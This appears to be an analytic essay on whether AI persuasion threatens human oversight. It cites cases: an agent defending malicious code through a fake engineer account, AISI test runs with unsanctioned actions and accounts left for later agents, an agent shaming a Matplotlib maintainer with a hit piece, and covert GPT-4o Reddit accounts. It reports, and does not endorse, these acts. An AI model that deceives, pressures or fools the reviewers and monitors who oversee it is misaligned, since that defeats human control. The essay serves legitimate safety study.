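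According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), a student spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. The student told Reuters that these replies made him doubt whether his accusation was fair. He consulted Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by it, and the program's creator eventually sided with him.

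This is a rare case of a person using an AI aid against an AI persuader outside an experiment. But the student had already found the malicious code and asked Claude to confirm his suspicion, so he might have held firm without Claude's help. His doubts included a worry about publicly accusing an innocent person, a risk that paid volunteers in a persuasion experiment don't face.

The failed attempt shows that an AI agent can try to manipulate a real reviewer without instructions to do so, and that people can stop it. It says almost nothing about how often they would. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

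(1 − p)ⁿ.

At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failure rules out only values of p above 95%. Ruling out values above 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

AISI could review every run, so it would probably have found successful attempts as well as failed ones. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

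Researchers disagree about what the agent's behaviour means. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes it more seriously because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers. The agent may also have believed that its targets weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the targets weren't real, but with invalid justifications. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

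The maintainer would have received the same messages whatever the agent believed. An agent's beliefs matter more when a monitor reads its reasoning, because a false but harmless-sounding explanation could hide the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such explanations could make monitoring harder.

AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Its security team noticed the activity through general network monitoring, up to three days after it began. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that cybersecurity specialists have since warned against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

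The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposed a change to Matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the change, so a volunteer maintainer closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer's character, in an apparent attempt to shame them into accepting the code. The agent had little chance of arguing past the rule because it didn't depend on the quality of the code, though such a rule also excludes good code.

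### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over

Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI's persuasiveness in the laboratory carried over to the US midterms of November 2026, and found little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but acknowledged that these weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI advertising should have favoured Republicans.

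The polling result is weak evidence, because many other things can cause a polling error, and polls would already have reflected the effect of any advertisement that voters saw early in the campaign. Also, most of the laboratory results concern conversations, not advertisements. In a study of more than 42,000 people that Simon describes, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages.

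A few campaigns did use chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one of them, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

share who engage × average shift among those who engage.

If each voter who replied moved by 10 points, about the average in the study Simon describes, the average shift across all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. A chatbot can therefore be very persuasive in conversation but have almost no effect on an election if few voters reply.

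Tadepalli and Simon both regard attention as the main limit on AI persuasion. Tadepalli points out that study volunteers agree to long conversations, probably don't hold their views very strongly and tend to trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to keep the voter from shutting the door. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest because AI makes the conversation cheap but doesn't make voters easier to reach. Voters also hear competing messages, and one side's gains may cancel out the other's.

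Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness. GPT-4o had scored at about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of forum.

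The Reddit accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. This deception may explain some of the difference between the two tests, which also measured persuasiveness in different ways. Still, persuasion worked at least as well outside the laboratory when the audience was already willing to listen.

An overseer is more like those Reddit users than like a voter who ignores a text message. The bank's reviewer has to read what the coding agent writes, so engagement is close to 100%. The reviewer may also have no settled opinion about a new piece of code, and normally has to rely on the agent for some of the facts. Being short of attention protects voters because they can ignore the message, but a reviewer still has to approve or reject the change. Matplotlib's maintainers, for example, were already struggling to keep up with low-quality contributions from coding agents.

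Competing messages are the one limit on persuasion that an organisation can deliberately recreate, by giving the reviewer a monitor or an opposing debater. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that this would be enough. It argues that an AI could also influence a person's allies and most of the information that person sees, and that people have often failed to give up false beliefs shared by those they trust. Others reply that politicians already cope with human experts who slant their advice, and that AI advisers will be no worse as long as decision makers can still follow the arguments.

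### Successes that nobody notices

Known cases of AI manipulation may be mostly failures because failures are easier to notice. Suppose AI agents make 100 attempts to manipulate reviewers and 30 succeed. If people discover half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, the known cases will include, on average, 35 failures and 0.6 successes. The success rate among known cases will then be under 2%, although the true rate is 30%.

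The same problem affects Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it might never learn of one that used another company's model.

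This doesn't justify assuming there are many hidden successes, since the same argument would work however few there were. The argument is also less convincing for elections than for oversight. An AI that changed millions of votes would affect the result even if no voter noticed the influence, but if an AI talked one reviewer into approving a back door, there would be no such trace, and the reviewer would probably remember it as an ordinary approval.

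Apparent successes in open-source projects are hard to interpret. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that created an account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 code repositories within two weeks. Maintainers of several major projects accepted some of them, and the agent then cited this record in emails offering paid services. The accepted code may have been good. If so, the maintainers were right to accept it, but they also helped the agent build the kind of record that makes people trust an adviser's next answer.

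Telling a good decision from a successful manipulation requires knowing whether the code was sound and what the maintainer would have decided without the agent's arguments. Ordinary work usually lacks the known answer and comparison group that experiments provide. Observation could in principle cover relationships lasting months or years, which experiments rarely do, but the consultants worked on a single exercise and the agent in AISI's test was active for only a few days.
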